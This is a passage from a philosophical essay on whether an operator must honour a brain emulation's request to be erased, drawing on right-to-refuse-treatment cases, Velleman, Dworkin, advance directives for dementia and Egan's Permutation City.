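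A would take with her any fear or false belief that the foundation has already given her. The foundation might also have rehearsed the interview with copies of her and kept the one that gave the best answers. And A can't be sure that the interview is real. OpenMind gave Emma fake escapes to see what she would do, so anyone who knew about such tests might treat every friendly stranger as another test. A friend could reassure A by mentioning something only the two of them know, but this works only if the foundation can't read her memories.

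To defeat all of these checks, an operator would have to falsify the log as it went along, tamper with the backup or B, and prepare A for an interview with someone the operator doesn't control. A small foundation would probably make a mistake, but a company like OpenMind might not. If an operator has that much skill and a lot to gain, an assessor should keep some doubt even when the checks find nothing wrong.

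### Ana's request

Suppose the foundation gives an outside assessor its log. The log records that engineers moved A to a cheaper server and lengthened the time steps in her simulation a fortnight before her distress began in A's time, or about a day and a half before on the foundation's calendar. They left B where she was. The change could explain why some of A's neurons fire at the same time. The assessor finds no edits to A's mood or memories, and the electricity bills are consistent with two running instances. But he also finds several messages in which a manager tells A how much she costs to run.

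The foundation may therefore have caused her distress by trying to save money. Nothing suggests that it did so to make her ask for erasure. The manager's messages are more worrying, because they could have made her feel that she ought to be erased, even if he was only being tactless.

A moves to the assessor's hardware for an interview, and the friend who sat in on the earlier ones comes too. A says, reasonably, that she can't be certain any of this is real. When the assessor asks what she would want if her upkeep cost the foundation nothing, she says she would still want to be erased.

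This answer isn't enough while the foundation can still put things right. The foundation should offer to restore the shorter time steps, keep the manager away from her and set aside money for her upkeep, so that she has no reason to feel like a burden. It should also tell her if another operator is willing to take her. Suppose she accepts the repair and stays with people she knows. After several weeks at human speed, her neurons no longer fire in step and her memory has improved, but she is still in severe distress and asks again. The foundation may well be responsible for her condition and owe her a great deal for it, but the assessor now has good grounds to treat the request as her own.

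He should also look at B. Nobody has yet asked whether her wish to go on is her own, and if she earns money for the foundation, it has a motive to keep her cheerful. If the log shows that engineers raised her mood, they should tell her, offer to reverse the change and ask her again. In the meantime they must still respect her wish to live, because even if they doubt that the wish is her own, she hasn't asked to die.

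## Deciding whether a valid request must be granted

Suppose the assessor concludes that A can make this decision and has made it freely. The foundation's repairs haven't relieved her distress, and she has asked again. The staff could accept all of this and still deny that they have a duty to erase her, just as a doctor may believe a patient is competent and still decline to help her die.

The strongest argument for a duty starts from the rights of hospital patients:

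1. A competent person may refuse an intervention that keeps her alive, and whoever is carrying it out must then stop.
2. Running an emulated person is an intervention that keeps her alive.
3. So an emulated person may refuse it.
4. Only the operator can stop it.
5. So if she refuses, the operator must stop.

The argument gives an emulated person only the same power to refuse life support that hospital patients have, and it doesn't assume a right to die.

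### Two patients who refused

Elizabeth Bouvia was 28 and had severe cerebral palsy and arthritis. She could move little more than her head and a few fingers, and morphine only partly relieved her constant pain. Doctors at a public hospital in Los Angeles County feared that she would starve herself, so they inserted a feeding tube against her written instructions. The trial court let the tube stay, partly because she could live another 15 to 20 years with it and partly because the court believed her real motive was suicide.

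In *Bouvia v. Superior Court* (1986), the California Court of Appeal ordered the hospital to remove Elizabeth Bouvia's feeding tube. The judges held that the right to refuse treatment isn't limited to dying patients, that using it "requires no one's approval", and that her motives were irrelevant. They thought it monstrous for doctors to claim a right to preserve a life that "someone else must live, or, more accurately, endure". California courts have kept to this position. A 2019 appeal decision, quoted in Alexi's *What rights does a competent adult have to refuse medical treatment*, cites the California Supreme Court's *Thor v. Superior Court (Andrews)* for the rule that a competent, informed adult can refuse any form of treatment, whatever the consequences for that person.

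The England and Wales High Court's *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002) concerned a 43-year-old social work manager who was paralysed from the neck down and breathed with a ventilator. From August 2001 her doctors accepted that she had capacity, but they couldn't bring themselves to switch the ventilator off. The judge, Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, ruled that the hospital trust had treated Ms B unlawfully since then, and awarded her damages that The Independent's *Miss B* puts at £100. The judge didn't ask whether dying was in Ms B's best interests, because a competent patient's right to refuse treatment doesn't depend on whether refusing is best for them.

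The doctors had offered Ms B a compromise: the ventilator would give her fewer and fewer breaths over about three weeks. She refused because she expected this to cause a slow and painful death, and the judge concluded that the plan seemed designed to help the staff rather than the patient. The foundation's engineers might similarly prefer to slow A down gradually, so that nobody has to end her run at a particular moment. At a thousandth of human speed, an hour of her time would take about six weeks of theirs, and she would seem almost still to them. But this would not relieve A's distress, because each hour of it would still last an hour for her.

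A spinal surgeon told the court that Ms B couldn't make an informed choice until she had tried rehabilitation and life outside hospital, which might take two years. He knew of patients who had wanted to die when newly injured and were later grateful that doctors had ignored their wishes. The judge thought this was probably excellent advice for most such patients but a bad test of consent, because people often have to choose or refuse a treatment before they have experienced it. So the foundation can recommend that A try further improvements, but it shouldn't require A to try them first.

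### Whether running her is treatment

These rulings help A only if running her counts as treatment. Cerullo (2016), in *The Ethics of Exponential Life Extension through Brain Preservation*, argues that preserving a brain to emulate it later should count as a life-saving medical procedure, which people may choose or refuse like any other. He has in mind people who refuse before they are emulated. A is already running, but this difference matters little because Ms B was already on her ventilator when she refused it.

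A more serious difference is that a ventilator acts on a patient who is already there, whereas A can't think or feel anything unless she is being run. Sandberg, as quoted by Chomanski, says that emulations' bodies are "not self-contained" and that they depend for survival on hardware they may not control. This suggests that the hardware is in a sense part of A's body, since it does for her what neurons and a heart do for a human. A doctor who stopped a patient's healthy heart at her request would be killing her, not withdrawing treatment. The ruling in Bouvia's case would then not support A's request, because the judges distinguished honouring a refusal from the direct acts that count as aiding a suicide.

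There are two reasons to doubt the comparison. The foundation once moved A to a cheaper server, and it would be odd to say that she changed bodies that day. It also has to keep buying electricity and replacing parts, so running her looks more like care that other people provide.

The difference between killing and withdrawing support also can't depend on whether someone has to act. Suppose the software halts unless an engineer confirms every hour that it should continue. The foundation could then end A's run by doing nothing, whereas with ordinary software someone would have to give a command. Her rights surely don't depend on which version the foundation installed. Switching off a ventilator also takes a deliberate act, but the law treats it as withdrawing treatment.

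But even if the hardware *is* A's body, that doesn't justify keeping her running, because the foundation would then be controlling another person's body against her will. The California Court of Appeal quoted Judge Benjamin Cardozo's principle that every adult of sound mind "has a right to determine what shall be done with his own body", and someone with that right can at least demand control of it. So if running A is a service, she can refuse it, and if it is the working of her own body, the foundation should hand over the controls. In the second case the foundation may not have to stop her itself, since she could do so once she had control.

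### From stopping her to erasing her

Even if all five steps are sound, they show only that the foundation must stop running A. It could then keep her saved state for centuries without breaching that duty. Cerullo adopts a definition of death as the irreversible loss of the information in a person's brain, so by his standard A wouldn't be dead.

A asked for erasure, so the argument must also assume that she has an interest in not being run again without her consent, and that this interest is strong enough to require the operator to destroy the means of running her.

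The order in Bouvia's case protects an interest of this kind. It required the hospital to remove the tube and prohibited it from reinserting that tube, or inserting any similar device, without her consent. Otherwise the staff could have removed the tube and put it back later the same day.

Even if a person who isn't running has no interests, the woman who woke after a restart would be running, would have A's distress and would remember having refused. A can care about that now, just as a patient about to have an anaesthetic can care about what will happen when she wakes.

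It is harder to show that this interest requires destroying anything, since a court order protected Bouvia without the hospital having to destroy its equipment. But a promise not to restart A would protect her less than that order protected Bouvia. Bouvia would have been awake to complain if the hospital had broken the order, whereas anyone who obtained A's file could restart her without the foundation's knowledge. Better security can reduce that risk but can't remove it while anyone holds a key to the file. If everyone destroys their keys so that nobody can ever read the file, the foundation has in effect erased her.

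The premise doesn't justify erasure for everyone. A person who wants to return after a cure, and accepts the risk of a wrongful restart, should get a pause instead. A's case is less clear-cut. She has said she would reconsider if the foundation found and fixed the cause of her distress, so she could gain from a cure. But she knows this and still thinks the risk outweighs the possible gain.

The further premise also brings back a problem that the first five steps avoided. If deleting a paused person's state ends her life, the deletion is a killing, and the foundation can't call it withdrawing treatment because the treatment has already stopped. The foundation has to argue instead that deletion takes from A only a chance of recovery that she understands and has decided not to wait for.

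When Ms B won her case, the High Court stressed that her past decision didn't bind her and that she could still reflect on what to do. A can reconsider only while she is running, so the foundation should give her time to do so before it stops her. Afterwards, it couldn't ask her anything without first restarting her.

### Being free to die and being owed help

Someone has a *liberty* to die if she does nothing wrong by ending her life, and a *claim* to help if another person would wrong her by not assisting. In 1983, Bouvia asked a different court to let her starve herself while a hospital in Riverside County cared for her. According to *Right to Refuse Overridden, Then Upheld for Young, Competent*, part of a US Army course on medical ethics, the court held that she might have the right to end her life, but not with the help of the hospital's staff. The court therefore recognized at most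 a liberty to die, and no claim to the staff's help.

Justice Compton, who agreed with the later ruling in Bouvia's favour, wrote separately that his colleagues had to "dance" around the issue. He had no doubt that she wanted to die and that only her disability prevented her from acting alone. He thought the right to die should include a right to get help from others, including doctors.

Most people could act on a bare liberty without help. A can't, because everything she does takes place in the foundation's software. Telling her that she is free to die is like telling someone in a locked room that she is free to leave. The liberty does imply that she does no wrong by wanting to die and that nobody should punish her for trying, but it gives her no way to carry out her decision.

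Bouvia's hospital hadn't caused her paralysis, but the foundation decides which commands A can give and which files she can reach. A jailer who unlocks a cell stops holding the prisoner rather than doing her a favour. So A may not need a claim to the foundation's help. If she has the liberty to erase herself, the foundation has a duty not to block her, and it might fulfil that duty by giving her control of her own state.

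This reasoning applies to A because the foundation created her dependence and continues to maintain it. It doesn't turn every liberty into a claim. For example, my freedom to visit Japan doesn't oblige my neighbour to pay my fare.

### A way out from the start

If operators have a duty not to block the exit, they arguably owe every emulated person a means of exit from her first day. Otherwise she would have no protection against an operator that ignored her requests or cut her off from everyone else. Chomanski quotes Schwitzgebel and Garza's view that whoever manages a simulated world has "the obligations of a god" towards those who live in it, and not trapping them there would be a modest obligation.

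There are good reasons not to let people erase themselves instantly, though. Someone might do it at the worst point of a misery that would have passed. An operator could also drive a person to erase herself and then say that she had chosen it freely.

Operators could have a more limited duty from the start: to let an emulated person pause herself at once, leave instructions about who may wake her and when, and privately ask an outsider for erasure. Pausing would give her immediate relief without ending her life because of one bad evening. An unscrupulous operator could restart her against her instructions, so someone else would need the power to enforce them.

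### When having the choice does harm

In *Against the Right to Die* (1992, later revised), David Velleman objects to offering people this choice at all. He argues that even if patients never made mistakes and chose death only when it was best for them, the option could still harm people who decline it, and even some who are right to take it.

He borrows the idea from Thomas Schelling and Gerald Dworkin. A night cashier who can open the shop's safe attracts robbers. When a robber arrives, the cashier is right to open the safe, but he would have been better off without the ability. Being given an option can also take away a default. If you invite someone to dinner, she can accept or refuse, but she can no longer be absent without having chosen to be.

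People are normally alive by default, but Velleman thinks that if a doctor offers a sick woman euthanasia, her family and friends will see her survival as her choice and may expect her to justify it. Their company may be most of what makes her life worth living, and she may reasonably fear losing their respect if they think she costs too much. She could then be right to choose death, even though she would have been better off without the offer. Stith (2011) similarly warns that infirm or dying people may upset their families by refusing death when it seems the sensible option.

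Emulated persons would be especially exposed to this pressure, because the operator can measure exactly what each of them costs. The foundation's manager has already told A her share of the costs. If every emulated person could choose to be erased, operators might ask them why they hadn't chosen it each time the electricity bill arrived.

Velleman makes an exception for patients who refuse treatment. They may refuse because they have a right not to be assaulted, and he accepts that society must protect this right even though the option to refuse harms some of them. So if running A without her consent violates one of her rights, his objection doesn't defeat her refusal to be run. It still applies to erasing her, and to giving an exit to people who haven't asked for one.

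The objection has little force against A's own request, since she raised the subject herself and a refusal wouldn't let her go back to living without having to choose it. For everyone else, its force depends largely on how they get the option. Velleman observes that people don't ordinarily think of themselves as rejecting suicide every day. If every emulation came with a way to end it that nobody mentioned, emulated people might not think of themselves as rejecting that option every day either, especially if the operator couldn't see who had considered using it. Some would probably still feel pressure and be worse off for having the option, but without it all of them would risk being kept in a life they couldn't leave.

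Velleman would let health professionals grant requests for euthanasia but never require them to. Under such a rule, A would have to rely on the discretion of the one foundation that holds her.

### Dignity and the sanctity of life

In *A Right of Self-Termination?* (1999), Velleman argues that a person may not trade her existence for relief from pain, just as she may not sell herself into slavery at any price. He distinguishes what is good *for* a person, such as that relief, from the value *in* her, which he follows Kant in calling dignity. What is good for her matters, he argues, only because she matters. In his view, others should usually trust her judgment about whether her life is worth living for her, but her opinion has no special authority on questions of dignity.

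Velleman quotes the philosopher Frances Kamm, who believes that someone whose whole life is focused on unbearable pain could "decline the honor of being a person". He replies that dignity isn't an honour that anyone can accept or decline. He agrees that death may be justified in Kamm's example, but for a different reason. Such pain leaves the person unable to choose any goal except relief, so her dignity, which depends on her rational nature, is already being lost for good.

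A passed her assessment because she could compare her options and respond to evidence, which suggests that her dignity is intact. So the evidence that makes her request valid also makes it wrong, on Velleman's view, to help her die for the sake of relief.

A can answer Velleman partly on his own terms. He says that dignity obliges us to respect people who exist, not to keep them in existence, and that suicide for relief is wrong because of the reason for it. But someone can want her misery to end because she takes herself seriously, without thinking that she is worthless. If A's good matters because A matters, that is a reason to care about her misery, and it is hard to see why it would be a reason to prolong it. A also fears that strangers will run her for their own purposes, which would be close to the slavery that Velleman regards as a violation of personhood.

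Velleman's view doesn't justify keeping her running either. He thinks it wrong to assist an immoral suicide, but he isn't sure he would forcibly prevent one. A bystander can avoid doing either, but the foundation can't while it controls the emulation, because keeping her running is also an act. Releasing her is the closest it can come to standing aside.

Many religious people would object that A's life isn't hers to end. On this view, suffering doesn't reduce the worth of a life, and even a competent person can't authorize its destruction. Responding to the Ms B ruling, the Christian Medical Fellowship (CMF, 2002) acknowledged that patients may refuse treatment but warned that autonomy was starting to take priority over the sanctity of life.

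Anyone who accepts the right to refuse treatment already accepts that respect for life doesn't require prolonging it by every available means. An absolute rule against ending an emulated life would require somebody to preserve it for as long as the hardware could be replaced, which is longer than any hospital can keep a patient alive.

Some versions of the doctrine may not cover A, who has a mind but isn't a living organism. Hershenov (2016), for example, bases our moral status on the kind of living creature we are, and extends it even to members of our species who have no mind. But we have assumed that A has the moral standing of a human being, so anyone who believes that human life is sacred should protect her in the same way. Such a person could agree to stop running A but not to destroy her state. That would give A relief but leave her exposed to the restart she fears.

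### People who depend on her

Velleman had had cancer, and he recalls being unsure who in his family would suffer most if he died. He asks whether a person has the right to deprive his children of a parent because life isn't worth enough to him, and then sets the question aside.

Suppose Ana had been raising a grandson, now six. He would still need her even if the request were valid, and his need could give A a strong reason to stay. A would owe him help in finding someone else to look after him, and a proper goodbye. But his need less clearly entitles the foundation to keep her running in severe distress, since few people would force-feed a competent patient because her grandchildren needed her.

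An emulated person, unlike a hospital patient, can also be paused. If the foundation ran A for an hour a week and paused her in between, she could see the boy every week for 12 years and live through only about 26 days. She would have to agree to this, and it would be an odd childhood for him, but she might be able to bear 26 days. B could also help if she wanted to, since she remembers the boy's early years just as A does.

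### An operator who refuses

Some of the engineers may feel unable to erase her. One of Ms B's doctors had spent her career trying to preserve life, and felt that she was "being asked to kill Ms B". Ms B accepted that individual doctors could refuse, but she was angry that the hospital wouldn't give her access to anyone who would help. The High Court largely agreed with her. It had great sympathy for the doctors, but less for the trust that employed them. Under its guidance, doctors who can't carry out a competent patient's wishes must find others who will. A professor at another hospital had offered Ms B a bed and was willing to carry out her wishes.

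Finding a willing colleague doesn't solve the problem for someone who believes that stopping A is murder, because to them it would be like finding someone else to commit the murder. CMF worried that the ruling implied the trust had a duty to arrange for the ventilator to be switched off.

This is a good reason not to require an individual engineer to give the command or recruit a replacement. It can't justify keeping A under the foundation's sole control, because the foundation would then be imposing its conscience on her life. If nobody at the foundation will give the command, it should give A the controls or transfer her to an operator she accepts, after checking that the new operator won't copy her or put her to work. It should also complete the handover promptly, since the judge criticised Ms B's trust for months of ineffective steps. Until then it still has to care for her, as Bouvia's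 hospital had to go on treating her pain after she refused the feeding tube.

### What three moral theories say about A

| View | Should the foundation stop running A? | Should it destroy her state? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy-based | Yes, because she has validly refused | Yes, if she still rejects storage | A change of mind |
| Welfare-based | Yes, if no remedy is close | Only if the risk of a restart outweighs the chance of a cure | Better treatment or safer storage |
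| Velleman's Kantian view | It should not help her die for relief, but it has no clear right to hold her | No, while her ability to reason is intact | Distress that destroys that ability |

On an autonomy-based view, the decision is A's because it is her life. The High Court quoted an earlier judgment that a patient may choose for reasons that are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". The staff therefore needn't agree that her life is bad. Respecting someone's choice usually means leaving her alone, and doesn't always require helping her. On this view it does in A's case, because the foundation controls her and she can't act on her choice until it does something.

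On a welfare-based view, the decision depends on what would be best for A. In the original version of his first essay, Velleman thought that an entitlement to help in dying was more likely to come from benevolence than from autonomy. He believed that continuing to live can harm someone so gravely that it would be wrong to cause or even allow that harm. The foundation does more than allow A's distress, because it keeps running her throughout. But pausing her would also end the distress, so her welfare supports erasure only if storing her is too dangerous.

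Velleman's Kantian view gives the foundation a reason not to be the one that erases A. Kamm, who also accepts the great value of being a person, would allow A to decline a life of unbearable pain. The foundation can't determine whether A's distress is that bad from how well she performed in the interviews, because people can reason well for an hour about a misery that takes up the rest of their day.

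None of the three views supports running A indefinitely against her will. The autonomy-based and welfare-based views could still conflict over her saved state if the staff expected a cure soon and trusted their security more than she does. In that case, the staff should tell her what they believe, show her their evidence, and ask her again before they stop running her, because she has said a cure might change her mind.

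## Weighing wishes expressed earlier

Before her scan, Ana signed a directive asking to be erased after one subjective year of severe distress with no remedy in sight. A now asks for the same thing, and her request is valid, so the foundation doesn't need the directive to authorize the erasure. The directive would matter much more if A had changed her mind or could no longer speak for herself.

An earlier wish can conflict with an emulated person's present state in four ways:

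- She asked to be erased in these circumstances, but now objects.
- She asked to be erased, and can no longer say what she wants.
- She forbade anyone to erase her, but now wants to be erased.
- She had her means of exit removed in advance, so that a later self couldn't use them.

A ban on erasure differs from a disabled exit because the operator can reconsider the ban when the emulated person asks. She has nobody to ask if the operator has gone and the exit no longer exists.

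Most of the philosophy on earlier wishes concerns dementia, where the person who wrote the directive had capacity and the patient has lost it. An emulated person may change just as much yet keep her capacity, so the arguments need some adjustment.

### Dworkin's case for earlier wishes

In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argues that we let people make bad decisions about their own lives because autonomy allows each person to shape a life around her own character and convictions. How that life ends is part of its shape, so a competent person may decide what should happen to her after she has lost those convictions. Dworkin calls this "precedent autonomy". He denies that we respect people's choices only because they usually know best what is good for them, since we also let people do things they themselves think are bad for them, such as smoking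 when they would rather not. If knowing best were the only reason, directives would carry little weight, because people are poor judges of circumstances they have never been in.

Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If he is competent when he begs, the doctors should give him blood, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow, because he is still in charge of his life and has changed his mind. If an accident has temporarily deranged him, Dworkin thinks the same plea can't cancel the document and a transfusion would violate his autonomy.

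Dworkin accepts a harsh consequence of the theory. If someone asked his doctors to withhold life-prolonging treatment and later, with severe dementia, pleads for it, his right to autonomy requires them to refuse. Dworkin allows that they may be unable to refuse, or may have other good reasons not to, but says that treating him would still violate his autonomy.

Dworkin later added an argument about welfare, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains. Experiential interests are interests in how life feels, and they lapse when the feeling is no longer possible. Nobody needs to satisfy an adult's childhood interest in playing with dolls. Critical interests are interests in having the things one cares about come true, whether or not one experiences them. A sailor who loves his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival,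 so it makes sense to look after the boat for his sake even after he dies. Dworkin thinks that a person's critical interests matter most and remain hers after she has forgotten them.

Dworkin's best-known example is Margo, a real patient with advanced Alzheimer's disease. As Sergeant (2024) recounts in *The problem of value change*, she listened to the same songs over and over and didn't remember her carers' names, but she read, painted and was one of the happiest people her observer had ever known. Dworkin asks us to imagine that years earlier she had asked not to have her life prolonged if she developed dementia. If she then develops a treatable illness, he thinks her doctors should let her die, both because she had decided this and because it would be better for her life as a whole.

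### Three replies

Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death when the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. Their decision affects only her present and future, so they should consider her current interests. According to *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences*, Dresser thinks it is nonsense to claim that matters such as dignity and privacy affect the well-being of many patients with severely impaired minds.

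This is persuasive about Margo, but it doesn't answer the example of the sailor. Most people think it matters whether we carry out a dead man's will, though he will never know. But looking after a boat harms nobody, while carrying out Margo's directive would end the life of someone who is enjoying it. One can believe in critical interests without thinking they justify ending her life.

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska accepts much of Dworkin's framework, but in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) she disputes his claims that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests and have lost the capacity for autonomy. His idea of that capacity combines having values with knowing how to act on them, and dementia often damages the second ability long before the first. Sergeant cites one of her examples, a patient who couldn't name the day of the week or find the bathroom but volunteered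 for research because she thought she should help her "fellow man". Other people can help such a patient act on her values, and Jaworska thinks those values should then outweigh the directive.

The ethicist Karin Jongsma objects that patients with dementia don't choose which values they keep. An athlete who can no longer run may decide to care about something else, whereas the patient's values change because of the disease. Sergeant replies with the case of Carl, who nursed his grandmother through dementia and told his doctor he wouldn't want life-extending care if he ever stopped recognising his family. A car crash then destroys his memories of her illness. When the doctor reminds him of his instructions, he says they no longer matter to him. Carl didn't choose this change, but it would be absurd to hold him to the old instructions.

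Carl's case is a good answer to Jongsma but not to Dworkin, because Carl is still competent and may revoke his earlier wishes. Sergeant needs his second version of the case to answer Dworkin. In that version, Carl has Alzheimer's and can't meet the test of capacity, but he still says that he enjoys the experiences he has left.

An engineer could deliberately do to an emulated person what the crash did to Carl. If the foundation had deleted A's memory of why she signed the directive, it should tell her and offer to restore the memory before treating her new view as settled.

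Jeff McMahan, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, thinks that the special concern each of us has for our own future should weaken as our psychological ties to our future self weaken. A woman with severe dementia has few memories or plans in common with the woman who signed her directive, so the signer's interests don't simply carry over to her. McMahan nonetheless thinks that the signer's wishes should take priority if the patient has lost the abilities that make someone a person, because the signer was rational and lived the longer and more unified part of the life. He also assumes that the patient has no strong interest in continuing to live. Jaworska, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, rejects this. She argues that a period of senility can do only limited damage to the story of a successful life, whereas the patient's whole survival is at stake.

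An emulated person's psychological ties to their earlier self can weaken without any loss of ability. If the emulation runs at ten times human speed, a directive signed 50 calendar years ago is 500 subjective years old. The signer may be almost a stranger to the emulated person, who may be wiser than the signer ever was. On McMahan's view, the signer would then have hardly any claim to decide for the emulated person.

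The table applies these views to an emulated person who has lost capacity. None of the four was writing about emulation, and the last two columns in particular go beyond what they said.

| View | Asked for erasure, now objects | Asked for erasure, can't say | Forbade erasure, now wants it | Had her exit removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Erase her, unless reasons other than autonomy prevent it | Erase her | Keep to the ban | Leave it closed until she regains capacity |
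| Dresser | Keep running her if she can enjoy her life | Decide by how she is faring now | Set the ban aside if living harms her | Reopen it if living harms her |
| Jaworska | Keep running her if she still values anything that gives her a reason to live | Follow the directive if she no longer values anything | Follow her present values, but not a passing impulse | Reopen it if her present values support that |
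| McMahan | Keep running her if she is still a person, otherwise follow the directive | Follow the directive | Follow her present wish if she is still a person | The weaker the ties, the less right she had to close it |

If she still has capacity, the table is unnecessary. Even on Dworkin's view, a competent person can cancel anything she wrote before.

But Dworkin uses "capacity" in a different sense from A's interviews, which tested whether she could make one particular decision. He means a general ability to run one's life by a coherent set of values, and he says it isn't tied to particular tasks. Suppose A couldn't grasp how a pause differs from erasure but otherwise managed her life sensibly. She might fail the interview, and the foundation could then decline to act on a new request for erasure, but that failure alone wouldn't entitle it to enforce an old one against her.

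### A Dutch prosecution

A court has had to decide how far a directive can replace a patient's present consent. In *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, Wijsbek and Nys (2022) describe the case of a woman they call Mrs Cornel, who learned in 2012 that she had Alzheimer's disease. Her mother had spent twelve years in an institution with dementia, and two of her brothers had died of Alzheimer's. She wrote that she wanted euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband, while she was still reasonably aware. In January 2015 she signed a new version, in which she asked for it "when I deem the time is right".

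That wording seems to leave the decision to a later self who would be unable to make it. She probably chose it because the Dutch medical association still required patients to confirm their wish just before a doctor acted on it, and her geriatrician had told her so. She had also signed a printed clause accepting that a doctor might act on the request when she might have changed her mind.

She entered a nursing home in March 2016. She was calm on most mornings, but her main moods were anxiety, anger and despair, and at night she banged on doors looking for her husband. She told the staff about 20 times a day that she wanted to die. But when Marinou Arends, the home's geriatrician, asked whether to help her die, the woman looked bewildered and said that would be going too far. Arends asked three times in all, and the woman never said yes.

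Arends consulted two independent doctors, the staff and the family, who all agreed that Mrs Cornel was suffering unbearably and had met the conditions in her directive. On the day, Arends secretly sedated her so that she wouldn't panic or resist, and didn't tell her what was about to happen. During the procedure Mrs Cornel half rose, and her son-in-law gently laid her back. Arends took the movement for a reflex, and an anaesthetist later agreed.

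Prosecutors charged Arends with ending a life on request and, as an alternative, with murder. She was the first doctor to stand trial under the Dutch euthanasia law of 2002. The district court in The Hague acquitted her in 2019, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in April 2020. According to Wijsbek and Nys, the district court found no legal rule that a doctor must ask an incompetent patient to confirm her earlier request, and didn't think such a rule would be reasonable. A directive that a patient wrote while competent legally takes the place of a present request.

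The ruling resembles Dworkin's precedent autonomy, but the case is less difficult for his theory than Margo's. Margo was happy, whereas Mrs Cornel was miserable, so a doctor who looked only at her present interests might have reached the same decision as Arends. The remaining dispute was whether her refusals counted. Wijsbek and Nys think that they didn't, because she no longer understood what euthanasia was and didn't recognise herself in a mirror. By the same reasoning, she wasn't requesting death when she said 20 times a day that she wanted to die, though this was good evidence of how she felt. Wijsbek and Nys support the Supreme Court's decision but sympathise with people who find it reprehensible to kill a conscious human being who doesn't know that it is about to happen.

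An operator could do this far more smoothly. It would need no sedative, because it could pause an emulated person mid-sentence and then delete her state. Nobody can be certain what Mrs Cornel meant when she half rose, but her movement made people ask whether she was objecting. An emulated person would have no chance to react, so there would be no such sign to question. An operator that means to act on a directive should therefore first tell the person what it plans to do, in words as simple as she needs, and record how she responds. This may frighten someone who can't fully follow it, which is a serious drawback, but without the conversation the operator would not find out whether she objects.

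The power to pause also gives the operator an option that Arends didn't have. Doctors treating the deranged Jehovah's Witness must decide today, because he will die without blood. If a fault has left A confused, the foundation can pause her while it works out how to repair the fault, then ask her once she can answer. The conflict between her earlier and present wishes may then disappear. But some damage may be beyond repair, and an indefinite pause would leave her at risk of being wrongfully restarted. A well-drafted directive would therefore say how long the operator may keep her paused while it looks for a repair.

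### What Ana could not have known

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience "transformative" if it changes how a person judges it. Someone deciding whether to become a parent, for example, can't yet see parenthood as she will afterwards. Wijsbek and Nys discuss how Emily Walsh uses this idea to argue against dementia directives. In her view, people who write "I don't want to live that way" don't know what living that way is like, and it may be better than they fear.

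Wijsbek and Nys make three replies:

- People can find out a good deal by talking to those who have dementia and watching them, as Mrs Cornel had done with her mother.
- Some people object to the loss itself, however it feels. The philosopher Govert den Hartogh says that being happy with the *Teletubbies* would be the culmination of the horror for him.
- Someone with severe dementia hasn't reconsidered her values, because she is no longer able to. Den Hartogh contrasts her with the biblical Saul, who revoked his old values when he became Paul.

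These are good replies about dementia, but two of them fail for Ana. If she was among the first people to be emulated, she had nobody to ask or watch. Quebec has accepted advance requests for assisted dying since October 2024, but only from people who have already been diagnosed with an illness that will take away their capacity. Those people know which illness they are writing about, while Ana may have been writing about a condition that nobody had yet been in.

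Unlike a patient with severe dementia, A can look back at what she used to believe and reject it, as Saul could. Walsh's objection is therefore stronger against a directive signed before a scan than against one about dementia.

It is also much easier to meet. After the emulated person has lived as an emulation for a while, the operator can show her the directive and ask whether she still wants it. Her answer will carry most weight if she gives it during a good period, because she will then know what emulated life is like without suffering the misery that the directive is meant for. Until she confirms it, the directive should count as provisional. The US President's Council on Bioethics' *The Limited Wisdom of Advance Directives* (2005) warns that people who plan ahead can never fully know the precise needs of the person they are planning for. Confirmation reduces that ignorance but won't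 remove it.

If the scan was so poor that she never has capacity after it, she cannot confirm her earlier directive. The directive is then the best evidence of what she wanted, and the operator should give it more weight than it would if she were able to speak. The Carboncopies Foundation is drafting an ethics framework for brain emulation that covers patients' informed consent. The consent form for a scan seems the natural place to ask people what they would want if their emulation never had capacity.

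The directive may not even be A's. Wijsbek and Nys argue that Mrs Cornel was no longer the same person in 2016 but was still the same human being, and that the best test of identity for human beings is biological. By that test, Mrs Cornel's directive was still hers, but Ana's directive is not A's, because Ana's body is dead and A has no body.

*Research Advance Directives* offers a way around this problem by arguing that a directive's authority needn't depend on strict identity between the person who wrote it and the person it concerns, even on a reductionist view of identity like Parfit's. This suits Ana's case well because A has Ana's memories and convictions, which are what a directive is meant to protect. But B has them too, so B inherits the same directive, and either of them can revoke it for herself.

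A much looser link would give the signer too much power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock think that someone who turns into a being that is no longer a person keeps "something like a property right" over it, much as people have some control over their own corpses. But unlike a corpse, a badly damaged emulation might still suffer or enjoy itself. An operator that already thinks of the emulated person as a file it owns could also use this view to justify treating her as property.

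### Binding a later self to stay alive

Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) opens with a copy of Paul Durham waking up inside a computer. As Vanderbeke (2024) recounts in *The Digital Hereafter*, the copy slowly realises what he is and decides to use the "bale-out" option that would end his run, but the original Durham has removed it. Durham's previous copies had all ended themselves within 15 subjective minutes of waking, and he wants this one for experiments. The copy curses his original, and later reflects that they are now "irreversibly different people".

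In Egan's novel, 15% of copies of the old and terminally ill choose to end their run, usually within hours, and every copy so far of someone young and healthy has done the same. These figures are invented and can't be used to predict what real emulations would do. But in the story they give someone good reason to expect that his later self will want to end its run, so he removes that option beforehand.

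Durham could say in his defence that the copy agreed, since until the scan they were one man, and that man knew there would be no exit. We let people restrict their later choices in other ways. In Homer, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. In psychiatry, a "Ulysses contract" is an arrangement in which a patient, while well, asks to be treated during a future episode of illness even if she refuses treatment then. Someone with bipolar disorder might sign one after a manic episode in which she spent her savings and drove away her friends.

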